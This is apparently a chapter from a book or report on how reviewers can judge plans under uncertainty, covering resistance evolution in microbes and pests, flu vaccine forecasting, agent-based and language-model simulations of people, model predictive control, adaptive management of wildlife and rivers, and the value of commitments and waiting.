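generations. As in the horizon formula for chaotic systems, the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting value. Making resistance a thousand times rarer at the start, one in a billion, only extends the delay from 20 generations to 30. The strength of the treatment matters more. If susceptible organisms survive 90 per cent as well as resistant ones, the delay is about 131 generations, but if they survive only 10 per cent as well, it is 6.

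The formula assumes that some organisms are already resistant and that offspring inherit resistance intact. The first assumption is usually true in a large population. If a suitable mutation occurs once in a billion cell divisions, ten billion divisions will produce about ten resistant bacteria.

### Penicillin and DDT

In 1940, before doctors used penicillin widely, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. At a London hospital, Mary Barber found that 14 per cent of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resisted penicillin in 1946, 38 per cent in 1947 and 59 per cent in 1948.

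Chemists then developed methicillin, which the enzyme can't easily destroy. Doctors began using it in about 1960, and British scientists reported resistant staphylococci in 1961. These bacteria had a different defence, an altered version of the protein that penicillins attack. Genetic analysis suggests that they had acquired it in the 1940s, before methicillin existed. Resistance is very likely in general but not certain. The bacterium that causes strep throat has not become resistant to penicillin after some 80 years of treatment.

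Insects also evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT. Swedish houseflies were resistant by 1946, and malaria mosquitoes in Greece by 1951, after about five years of spraying. When the World Health Organization launched its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, it planned to spray intensively for a few years and eliminate the parasite before the mosquitoes became resistant. The campaign succeeded in many countries, but in others it took too long, and in 1969 the organisation gave up the goal of rapid worldwide eradication. Resistance was one reason, along with a shortage of money and weak health services.

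### Refuges for susceptible insects

Since 1996 farmers have grown cotton and maize that carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) for proteins that kill certain insects. To slow resistance, American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge for susceptible insects.

A refuge works best if resistance is recessive, which means an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on the Bt crop. Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant and a tenth of the crop is refuge. Of every million young moths, about one has two resistant copies. The Bt crop kills nearly all the others that feed on it, but 100,000 survive in the refuge. The resistant moth will almost certainly mate with one of these, and their offspring will have only one resistant copy unless the refuge moth also carries one. Most of those offspring die if they feed on the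 Bt crop.

If the share of resistant gene copies is $q$ and the refuge is a fraction $\phi$ of the crop, then while $q$ is small it grows each generation by about

$$\Delta q\approx\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,q^2.$$

In this example, resistant copies take about 110 generations to reach half the total, or more than 20 years for a moth with five generations a year. If a single copy were enough for survival, they would take about four generations.

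The history of the pink bollworm, a moth that attacks cotton, fits this theory. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, resistance did not increase for more than a decade, and a programme that also released sterile moths later eradicated the pest. In India, where most farmers ignored the refuge rules, resistance appeared within about seven years of Bt cotton's introduction in 2002. Arizona and India differ in other ways, so refuges may not explain the whole difference.

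The conditions weren't met for the western corn rootworm. The first Bt maize against it, introduced in 2003, was not poisonous enough to kill nearly all the insects with one copy of a resistance gene. In 2002 most members of a scientific panel had advised American regulators to require a 50 per cent refuge, but the regulators required only 20 per cent. By 2009 some fields in Iowa contained resistant rootworms.

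### Choosing next winter's flu vaccine

Influenza vaccines require a forecast of which variants will be common, because manufacturers need about six months to make them. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter each February. In March 2014, weeks after that year's recommendation, scientists detected new H3N2 variants. These dominated the following American winter, and the vaccine reduced the risk of influenza serious enough for a doctor's visit by about 19 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in good years.

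The model in Łuksza and Lässig's *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (2014) usually predicted which large branches of the virus's family tree would grow over the next year. It scores strains higher for mutations that help the virus escape existing immunity and lower for mutations likely to damage it. But Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues, in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), found that a mutation's recent rise was little help in predicting its future. Mutations that had risen to 30 per cent of viruses later spread to all of them about as often as expected by chance.

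AI may improve the choice of strains for flu vaccines. In tests on ten past seasons, VaxSeer, a system developed at MIT, chose a better-matched H3N2 strain than the World Health Organization in nine. Neither can choose a variant that has not yet appeared. Faster manufacturing would help more with this than a better model, because strains could be chosen later, after more variants have appeared.

### Planning for resistance

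A reviewer can usually assume that a plan to kill a large, fast-breeding population will produce resistance, and can often estimate roughly when. An error in the starting frequency of resistance changes this estimate only slightly. In the halving example, if resistance is ten times more common than the planner thinks, it arrives only 3.3 generations sooner. The estimate is much more sensitive to how strongly treatment favours resistant organisms, so the reviewer should ask how the planner measured that advantage.

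The form of resistance is harder to foresee, since bacteria may destroy a drug, pump it out or change the part it attacks. Past treatments sometimes help predict it. DDT and the pyrethroids, a later group of insecticides, attack the same channel in insects' nerve cells, so some insects that had adapted to DDT already resisted pyrethroids to some extent. A replacement that works differently is therefore a better backup, though resistance to it may also evolve.

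The reviewer should also ask how soon monitoring would detect resistance. When one insect in 1,000 is resistant, monitors need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the halving example, detection at that frequency would leave ten generations before half the population is resistant, or two years for a pest with five generations a year. If a replacement takes five years to develop, work on it has to begin before anyone finds the first resistant insect.

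## Simulating how people will respond

The formula for resistance works because every susceptible insect faces roughly the same odds. People who face a new policy differ much more, and many wait to see what others do. An agent-based model simulates them individually. The modeller creates a population of agents, such as households and firms, gives each agent rules for deciding what to do, and specifies which agents meet or trade. A computer then works out the consequences step by step.

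Many of the rules involve chance, so the modeller runs the simulation hundreds of times with the plan and hundreds of times without it, then compares the two sets of outcomes. For the electric car credit, the agents might be drivers with different incomes and dealers who raise prices when stocks run low. Suppose the credit adds between 20,000 and 60,000 sales in 90% of the runs. That range accounts for chance but not for the risk that the rules are wrong.

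### Schelling's segregation model

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a model simple enough to run with coins on a chessboard. Agents from two groups occupy all but a few squares of a grid, and each agent has up to eight neighbours. An agent stays if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise it moves to an empty square.

Suppose the required share is 30 per cent, so an agent with eight neighbours needs at least three from its own group. An agent with only two moves away. Those two neighbours then have one fewer neighbour from their own group, so they may leave too. At a random start, about half of an agent's neighbours are from its own group. By the end of a typical run, about 70 per cent are. The groups separate even though every agent would have been content as a minority in a mixed neighbourhood, a result few people would guess from reading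 the rule.

### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria's economy with one agent for each person and firm. The model includes about 4.7 million people in the labour force, 4.1 million outside it, and firms in 62 industries. The agents follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation by fitting a simple equation to past figures. The researchers started the model from the actual state of the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, and averaged 500 runs from each start to forecast up to three years ahead.

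Simulating almost nine million people brought no measurable gain in accuracy for national output. The typical error was within 6 per cent of that of a one-line equation that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth. A standard DSGE model did about as well on output but much worse on interest rates. The simulation's detail lets economists forecast individual industries or simulate a lockdown, but the test did not cover predictions of a new policy's effects. The forecasts also relied on revised statistics, some of which take four or five years to appear, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time.

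### Two models in the pandemic

In the summer of 2020, researchers used an agent-based model called Covasim to help choose sites for a Covid-19 vaccine trial. The trial needed places where many people would soon catch the virus. The model's 100,000 agents met at home, school, work and in the community. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) compares Covasim's projections for 72 places with what happened two to three months later. For each place, the modellers had run five scenarios for future restrictions and used the lowest and highest results as their range.

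The number of detected cases fell within the projected range in only 27 places, and most of the other projections were too low. In Paris, the model projected that at most 0.52 per cent of residents would test positive in 30 days, but 3.7 per cent did. New York counted as a success, but the projected range there was 741 to 416,358 infections.

The projections were right in 25 of the 51 places where governments roughly followed one of the assumed scenarios, and in only two of the other 21. Wrong assumptions about policy therefore explain many of the failures, but about half of the projections failed even when the assumptions were roughly right. Governments often change restrictions because cases are rising, so the modeller has to simulate them as part of the reflexive system.

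The University of Illinois used an agent-based model to plan its reopening that August. *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated students who attend university activities and socialise off campus. Without precautions, each infected student passed the virus to about three others. With masks and distancing, the number stayed above one, so cases would still have grown. Adding twice-weekly testing for everyone reduced it to 0.35, and the university adopted this schedule.

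Researchers at the University of Illinois expected about 700 COVID-19 cases in the whole autumn term, but there were more than that in under two weeks of classes, according to Michigan Public (2020). CU-CitizenAccess' *U of I COVID-19 cases surge as total cases surpass 3,000* (2020) gives a total of 3,421 by early November. The model had allowed for parties, but the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, one of the modellers, said in a briefing quoted by Time that it had not included students who went to them knowing that they were infected.

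The university told undergraduates to leave home only for essential activities for two weeks, and tested those in the worst-affected buildings three times a week. The share of people testing positive fell from 2.86 per cent on 30 August to 0.25 per cent on 12 September. In October the modellers compared new simulations with actual cases and estimated that compliance had generally been between 50 and 70 per cent. Over the term, the average number of people infected by each case was often between 0.75 and 0.85. An earlier simulation of the full programme with 60 per cent compliance had predicted 0.5.

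The model therefore forecast far too few cases, but it was probably right that frequent testing could bring an outbreak under control. The campus had no Covid-19 hospitalisations or deaths that term. Ranoa and colleagues say they can't determine how much each measure contributed.

### Agents that are language models

The Illinois modellers could not include a behaviour they had not thought of. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of traditional agent-based models, because the modeller has to anticipate every factor that affects people's decisions. Language models learn from text about many kinds of human behaviour, so some researchers use them in place of rules written by the modeller. They give the model a description of a person and a situation, and ask what that person would do.

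*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI can simulate real individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the main measures two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each participant.

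When the model received only demographic details, such as age and race, it matched 60.4 per cent of a person's answers to a long-running national survey. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent. With the interview and the person's answers to other questions, the model matched 72.8 per cent. The participants repeated their earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the model's result is fairly close to the best anyone could expect.

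The simulated population as a whole was less realistic:

| Measure | Real participants | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Median size of experimental effects, relative to real participants | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

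Too little spread is a serious problem when a few unusual people can start a chain reaction. Suppose that depositors' anxiety follows a bell curve and that the most anxious 2.3 per cent will withdraw their money at the first rumour. If the simulated depositors have 0.87 times the real spread, only 1.1 per cent will do so. At 0.70 times, only 0.2 per cent will, and the simulation might miss a bank run.

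The simulated people were also too rational. In the games, they chose the option that earned them the most money more often than real people did, and adding interviews did not reduce the gap. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests that this comes from the underlying language model, which would explain why more information about the person doesn't remove it. The simulations predicted individual choices no better than using the average choice as the prediction for everyone.

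### Predicting the effects of untried policies

A reviewer mainly needs to know how a plan would change people's behaviour. A simulation can imitate their present behaviour well and still get this wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions to encourage concern about climate change. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as predictions from simple statistical models, but the simulations' errors about the interventions' effects were about twice as large as those models' errors.

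Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a careful user might do before an experiment. This prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The simulated people also acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief about climate change and action was 0.11 among real participants, but at least 0.39 in simulations with one of the models.

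*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on a Swedish trial that measured Covid-19 vaccination. After training on related trials and surveys, the models predicted that a payment of 200 kronor would change the share of people who got a first vaccination by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The actual effect was an increase of 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. When the models were instead trained on data from a fifth of the trial's own participants, they predicted vaccination rates much more accurately. But their errors in predicting the effects of the trial's treatments were not smaller, by a statistically significant amount, than the errors from assuming that no treatment had any effect.

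Both studies used older or smaller models than Claude Opus 5.5, and other results are more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the research plans for 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models' forecasts of 3,068 effects were substantially better than guessing zero or the average effect in other papers, and more capable models seemed to do better. These models forecast the effects directly instead of simulating each participant. That may be easier, because they could draw on how large such effects usually are and didn't have to get many separate reactions right.

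Simulations seem better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulated effects were several times too large, but their sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants responded in the same direction as real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, though the simulated effects could be the wrong size. The paper recommends using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

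### Why a good fit to the past can mislead

Many different sets of rules can produce the same history. If, on average, 70 per cent of a city resident's neighbours are from the resident's own group, the cause could be the mild preferences Schelling described, differences in income, or landlords who refuse tenants from one group. A model built on any of these could fit the city's records, but a law against discrimination by landlords would have a large effect only in the model built on landlords' refusals. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that agent-based models have enough adjustable numbers to match any observed pattern. They respond by taking as many numbers as possible from censuses and national accounts, but these records don't fully show how people make decisions.

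Rules that describe people's behavior correctly today may fail under a new policy, a problem known as the Lucas critique. The agents in the Austrian model form their expectations of growth and inflation from past figures. If the government announced a large tax cut for next year, those expectations would not change until the cut had affected the economy.

Small details can also change the result. If Schelling's agents require 80 per cent of their neighbours to be from their own group, hardly any of them can find an acceptable square on a crowded grid, so they keep moving and the groups stay mixed. Someone who tested only the 30 per cent rule would probably expect stronger preferences to produce more segregation.

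Simulated agents that learn can discover responses their designers did not think of. Before the Nasdaq stock market began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar in 2001, researchers simulated the change with traders that included learning programs. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) reports that they predicted parasitic strategies might become more effective. Nasdaq's own study later found that traders were stepping in ahead of customers' orders more often. Outkin, who helped to build the model, considers most of its predictions correct, but some were hard to get wrong, such as an increase in trading volume of between 15 and 600 per cent. Learning agents can also use only the actions that the simulation allows, so a simulated trader can't lobby a regulator if the model doesn't include one.

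### What a reviewer can learn from a simulation

A simulation can reveal a possible failure more reliably than it can rule one out. If infected students hold parties in a few runs and cases soar, the reviewer knows what to investigate and can ask the university how it would respond. The failure may be a quirk of the model, but checking this usually takes little work. If 500 runs produce no failure, the reviewer can be about 95 per cent confident that the plan fails in less than 0.6 per cent of simulated runs, but this figure doesn't account for behaviour that the model leaves out.

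A reviewer can also use a simulation to find which assumptions a plan depends on. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cornell University did this with a model that tracked groups of people instead of individuals. Uncertainty about a single number could change the forecast by more than 500 infections, from a baseline of about 250. The modellers therefore looked for the combinations of assumptions under which an outbreak would get out of control. They concluded that frequent testing and other measures would contain the virus across the plausible range.

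They also simulated teaching online instead. Many students planned to return to the town anyway, and the university would have struggled to make them get tested for the virus. An outbreak was therefore also likely with online teaching in many of the cases where reopening would have been unsafe. Cornell reopened, and fewer than 1,044 students and employees caught the virus that academic year.

A reviewer can test language-model agents by changing the plan and checking whether the simulated people respond sensibly. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate interventions to argue against their original message. The simulated beliefs generally shifted in the expected direction, but the simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. This inconsistency would give a reviewer good reason to distrust the predicted actions, even without experimental results.

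*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, suggests that simulations are most useful when people can observe the normal situation directly and discuss outcomes in practical terms. Unlike a thirty-year pension reform, an evacuation drill meets these conditions, because planners can watch how people leave a building and compare that with the simulation.

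### When the planner and the reviewer use the same simulator

Suppose a planner tries 1,000 plans in a simulator and submits the one with the best result. None of the plans would do any good, but the simulator's estimates of their benefits are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of $5 million. The best plan will appear to be worth about $16 million. A reviewer who uses the same simulator will get the same figure, and more runs won't help, because the error comes from the simulator's rules.

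A second simulator would on average show no benefit if its errors were unrelated to the first's, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will still show a benefit of about 13 million dollars. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share many errors. Before Batistoni and colleagues gave their four open models extra training, three of them predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education. The real participants showed little sign of this.

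Disagreement between simulators is therefore more informative than agreement. The four models' predictions for the Swedish payment all differed, so at least three had to be wrong. As with weather models, agreement is stronger evidence if the planner's and reviewer's simulators were built from different data and the planner has not used the reviewer's.

A trial with real people avoids the simulators' shared errors, but it has to be large enough. In the Ghanaian trial that Batistoni and colleagues studied, the pilot sample had only ten or eleven villages in each group. In that sample, the larger of two cash payments seemed to reduce vaccination by 7 percentage points, but in the villages set aside for testing the models, it seemed to raise vaccination by 11 points.

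## Replanning as events unfold

Errors in a simulator do less harm if the planner can change course when events turn out differently. A driver crossing a country can manage with a rough route and a clear view of the next few hundred metres, without predicting every lorry and gust of wind. A reviewer can't approve the steering movements in advance, just as they can't approve the nudges that steer a chaotic system, but they can check how the driver chooses them and whether the brakes work.

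### Receding-horizon control

Engineers have a standard method for this kind of planning, called receding-horizon control or model predictive control, which oil refineries began to use in the 1970s. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a short window, such as the next ten steps.
3. Carry out only the first action.
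4. Measure again and make a new plan.

The calculation in the second step is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N),\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),$$

where $x_0$ is the measured state, $u_k$ are the actions, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the cost of one step. The last term, $V_f$, is an estimate of all the costs after the window ends. The controller will probably never carry out most of the actions it plans. It works them out because the best first action depends on what can follow, just as a chess player thinks several moves ahead but makes only one.

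Suppose that a system doubles every deviation from its target at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $w_t$ is a random disturbance of at most 1 millimetre. Under an open-loop plan, a starting error of 1 millimetre grows to 1,024 millimetres in ten steps, even without disturbances. Now suppose that the controller measures the deviation at each step to within 1 millimetre and applies a correction of minus twice the measured value. This leaves at most twice the measurement error plus the latest disturbance, or 3 millimetres. The same limit holds after ten steps or a million, although nobody could predict the individual corrections.

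This only works if the controller can measure well enough, push hard enough and respond soon enough. If the sensor is accurate only to a metre, the deviation can reach 2 metres. If the largest possible correction is 10 millimetres, the controller can bring a deviation of 9 millimetres down to 8, then 6, then 2. But a deviation of 11 millimetres grows to 12, then 14, then 18, and the controller can't recover without a lucky disturbance. If measurements arrive $d$ steps late, the largest deviation becomes

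$$2^{d+1}s+(2^{d+1}-1)\,w,$$

where $s$ is the largest measurement error and $w$ the largest disturbance. In the example, a delay of three steps raises the limit from 3 to 31 millimetres, and a delay of ten steps raises it to about 4 metres. Feedback therefore doesn't make the predictability horizon irrelevant. The controller has to notice a problem and respond well within it.

### What can be proved, and how a short window misleads

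Control theorists can prove that some of these controllers will always stay within their safety limits. The main requirement is that every plan end in a state from which a simple backup rule could keep the system safe indefinitely. Once the controller has found such a plan and carried out its first action, the rest of the plan is still available, and adding one step of the backup rule makes it full length again. The controller therefore always has at least one safe plan.

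A similar argument can show that the system will approach its target. If $V_f$ is at least as large as the cost of following the backup rule, and $V(x_t)$ is the lowest total cost the controller can find at time $t$, then

$$V(x_{t+1})\le V(x_t)-\ell(x_t,u_t).$$

The total penalty falls at each step by at least the penalty for that step. The total can't fall below zero, so the penalty for each step must shrink towards zero. If the penalty is zero only at the target, the system approaches the target.

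Both proofs assume that the model is correct. Stronger versions allow for disturbances up to a stated size by requiring the plan to keep a margin from every limit, but they guarantee nothing if a larger disturbance arrives. A reviewer can ask how the planner chose that size.

A controller can fail even with perfect measurements if its plans don't have to end in a safe state. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If its controller plans two seconds ahead, each plan covers only the next 60 metres, so the car won't start braking for a wall until the wall is within that distance. By then the car can't stop in time, even if the controller replans a hundred times a second.

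A plan can also look good because its costs come after the window ends. Suppose the operator of a hydroelectric dam plans one week ahead and gives no value to the water left at the end of the week. The plan that scores best is to sell as much electricity as possible now, even if electricity will be worth twice as much next month. A longer window would help, as would a sensible value for the remaining water in $V_f$. The reviewer should ask what the planner assumes about everything after the window.

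### When long-range forecasts are worth having

The economist Kenneth Arrow served as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. He recalled that some of his colleagues found their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, calculated how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adjust. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a level $X$ in each period, such as a firm's output, while the ideal level $\theta$ keeps changing. The loss in each period is

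$$\tfrac12(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the cost of adjustment. One jump of 10 units costs ten times as much to make as ten steps of 1 unit, so an early warning saves money.

The best choice is a weighted average of the old level and the forecasts of the ideal level for the current and all future periods. Millner and Heyen consider $\alpha=3$ a fairly large adjustment cost. With that value, and with each period's losses counting 5 per cent less than the previous period's, their formula gives the old level a weight of 58 per cent, the forecast for the current period 19 per cent and the forecast for the next period 11 per cent. The forecast for ten periods ahead gets only 0.05 per cent.

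Forecasts of a given date improve as it approaches. Considering each lead time separately ignores this improvement, so distant forecasts can still look the most valuable, because the distant future is the most uncertain. To account for the improvement, Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a fixed, imaginary amount of accuracy to divide among all lead times. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, where a period is the time between forecast updates, such as a day or a year. Even when adjustment was very expensive, the decision-maker put little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

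The result depends on the kind of decision. In the model, every adjustment takes effect at once, no choice is final, an error of a given size does the same harm in all conditions, and the decision-maker can't affect those conditions. Millner and Heyen think the model fairly describes a place adapting to climate change, but not the world deciding how much to emit. The American Economic Association's summary of their work contrasts adjustable decisions with a farmer's choice of crop, which has to last the whole season. For that choice, a forecast of next week's weather can't replace a forecast of the season.

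### Policies as experiments

Adaptive management applies replanning to fisheries, forests and wildlife, where managers often don't know which model of the system is right. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the 1970s and set it out in books published in 1978 and 1986. According to Rist's *Adaptive management*, they were partly responding to frustration with attempts to predict such systems by modelling. They proposed treating each policy as an experiment. Managers write down competing models, predict what each policy would do under each model, choose a policy, monitor the result and revise their confidence in the models.

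How much managers learn depends on the policy they choose. Suppose two models of a duck population seem equally likely. Under one hunting policy, the first model predicts 8 million ducks next spring and the second predicts 7 million. If the count is 7.2 million, with a standard error of 0.5 million, confidence in the second model rises from 50 to 77 per cent. If the models had instead predicted 7.5 and 7.4 million under another policy, the same count would have raised confidence in the second model to only about 52 per cent.

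In passive adaptive management, managers choose the policy that looks best under their current beliefs and learn what they can from the results. In active adaptive management, they also count the value of learning, so they may choose a policy that looks slightly worse now because it will show which model is right. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, point out that the active form isn't always better. An experiment may harm part of the system, and it is hardly worthwhile if the results would not improve later decisions much.

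### Thirty years of duck counts

The longest-running example is probably the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. Every year, surveyors count ducks and the ponds they breed on, and a published procedure turns the results into a recommendation for a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season. In the Atlantic and Mississippi regions, the open seasons last 30, 45 or 60 days, according to CustomsMobile's *Duck season regulatory alternatives*. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) says the programme began in 1995 and that these options have hardly changed since 1997.

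One of the main questions was whether hunting reduces the number of mallards that survive the year. The compensatory hypothesis is that, up to a certain level of hunting, nearly all the birds shot would have died anyway. Under the additive hypothesis, each bird shot is an extra death. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) reports that confidence shifted towards the additive hypothesis, which led to more cautious hunting rules than in the programme's early years. The programme is passive, but Johnson (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, estimated that an active version would do only slightly better.

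In 2026 the mallard count fell to 5.9 million, 26 per cent below the long-term average, according to HuntingLife. Yet Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts another liberal season in 2027–28, because the models still indicate that this much hunting is sustainable. Scientists quoted there blame drought and the loss of wetlands for most of the decline. If they are right, a shorter season would do little to reverse it. But managers who keep choosing the same season learn little about how a shorter one would affect the population.

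### Why so few programmes are carried through

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, traps sand that used to build beaches downstream in the Grand Canyon. In 1996 its managers released a week-long artificial flood to lift sand from the riverbed. New sandbars formed but soon eroded, and scientists found that much of the sand had come from older sandbars upstream. The managers therefore timed later floods to follow storms that had washed new sand into the river. Learning was slow partly because, as Westgate and colleagues note, there is no second such river and dam for comparison. Researchers instead have to compare several models with what the river does after each release.

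Smallmouth bass, a predatory fish from the reservoir, are a newer problem at the dam. As drought lowers the reservoir, more bass pass through the dam and the river below it gets warmer. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, warn that managers under pressure may want a single authoritative forecast of how bad the invasion will be. They recommend writing down competing hypotheses, deciding what to monitor, and stating in advance how the response will change with the evidence.

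In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never ran an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. Walters attributed these failures to too little funding for monitoring, officials' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people prepared to lead such complicated work.

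Westgate and colleagues searched the research literature and found much the same:

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that discussed adaptive management | 1,336 |
| Articles that claimed to put it into practice | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with an explicit model | 13 |

Only three of the 13 lasted more than ten years. The search could have missed programmes whose managers never published their results, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting, so the true number may be higher.

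Johnson and Pine argue that these failures are predictable. An official who calls a policy an experiment admits not knowing whether it will work, and changing it later can look like admitting a mistake. Agencies therefore often monitor a policy without deciding what would make them change it. Years later, they write, "the program has data but no learning". Legal requirements may not be enough to prevent this. In a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters says that California law required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine reserves, and many interested groups helped choose the sites, but few cared about monitoring whether the reserves worked.

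### When new information comes too late

Some actions can't be undone, however quickly the planner learns. In 1974 Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this should count against an irreversible project even if the decision-maker doesn't mind risk. Suppose a dam would be worth 60 million dollars if a government builds it now, or 55 million if it waits a year. The valley it would flood has a 50 per cent chance of being worth 100 million dollars as a nature reserve and a 50 per cent chance of being worth nothing. A survey will find out within the year. Building now is worth 60 million dollars and never building is worth 50 million on average, so building now seems best. But waiting for the survey and then choosing is worth

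$$0.5\times100+0.5\times55=77.5\text{ million dollars}.$$

Without the survey, waiting would be worth 55 million. The difference of 22.5 million is what Arrow and Fisher called the quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice. It would be zero if no useful information were coming. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a species will die out before the survey is finished.

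Replanning can also come too late when an action's effects are delayed. Suppose a chemical takes 20 years to seep from farmland into a well, and regulators plan to ban it as soon as it appears there. By then, another 20 years' worth of the chemical is already seeping towards the well. Measuring it in the soil just below the fields would give much earlier warning. Resistance to a pesticide can also build up unnoticed.

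Thresholds are dangerous because a system can change little with each small step until one step changes it drastically. A shallow lake may stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it, then quickly turn murky with algae. It may not clear again until nutrients fall far below the level at which it turned murky. Systems sometimes recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a threshold, but this warning isn't reliable. A manager who raises the fertiliser limit a little each year and watches for harm may discover the threshold only by crossing it. The manager has to estimate a safe margin from other evidence, such as what happened in similar lakes.

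### Promises that people rely on

Replanning can also go wrong because people expect it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If the government will not pay for flood defences, people have a good reason to stay away. But they know that once there are enough houses, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build. The government makes a sensible decision at every stage and ends up with houses on the flood plain and the cost of defending them. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, cancelling its patent lets everyone use it cheaply, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

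Kydland and Prescott apply the argument to inflation. Let $x$ be inflation, $x^e$ the inflation people expect, and $u^*$ the normal rate of unemployment, all in per cent. To put numbers on their argument, suppose that unemployment is

$$u=u^*+0.5\,(x^e-x)$$

and the government wants to minimise $x^2/2+8u$. Whatever people expect, its best choice is 4 per cent inflation. If they expect zero, 4 per cent costs 8 units in inflation but saves 16 by lowering unemployment by 2 points. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent, and unemployment stays at its normal rate. The country gets the inflation without the jobs. A binding promise of zero inflation would have been better.

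They also simulated a government that repeatedly re-estimated how firms respond to an investment tax credit and then chose a new policy. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy more stable, but the government finally settled on a policy that was worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round. Each new policy changed the behaviour the government had just measured, as the Lucas critique predicts.

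Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules that everyone can understand, so that it is obvious when a government breaks them. They suggest that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. Like a tax credit tied to unemployment, a binding rule can still respond to events, and people can rely on it as long as the government can't easily rewrite it.

The drawback of binding rules is that nobody can write one for every situation. When infections rose at the University of Illinois in 2020, administrators needed to add restrictions within days. A government that cares about its reputation may keep its promises even without a law. Binding rules are most useful when people make long-lasting decisions, such as where to build a house, based on what they expect the government to do.

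### Approving a rule for replanning

The reviewer of such a plan first needs to know how much it leaves open. *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (Indiana University, 2015) describes a case about dams on the Columbia River in which a judge criticised "vague" promises to take unspecified actions if certain conditions arose. A better plan would state which measurement triggers which action. If the plan is to follow the model's daily recommendation, the reviewer is approving the model, its objective and its safety limits. Any later change to these should also need approval.

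The reviewer should then check that the indicators will reveal a problem while there is still time to act, and that someone will keep paying for the measurements. It also helps to have at least one indicator that the planner can't manipulate.

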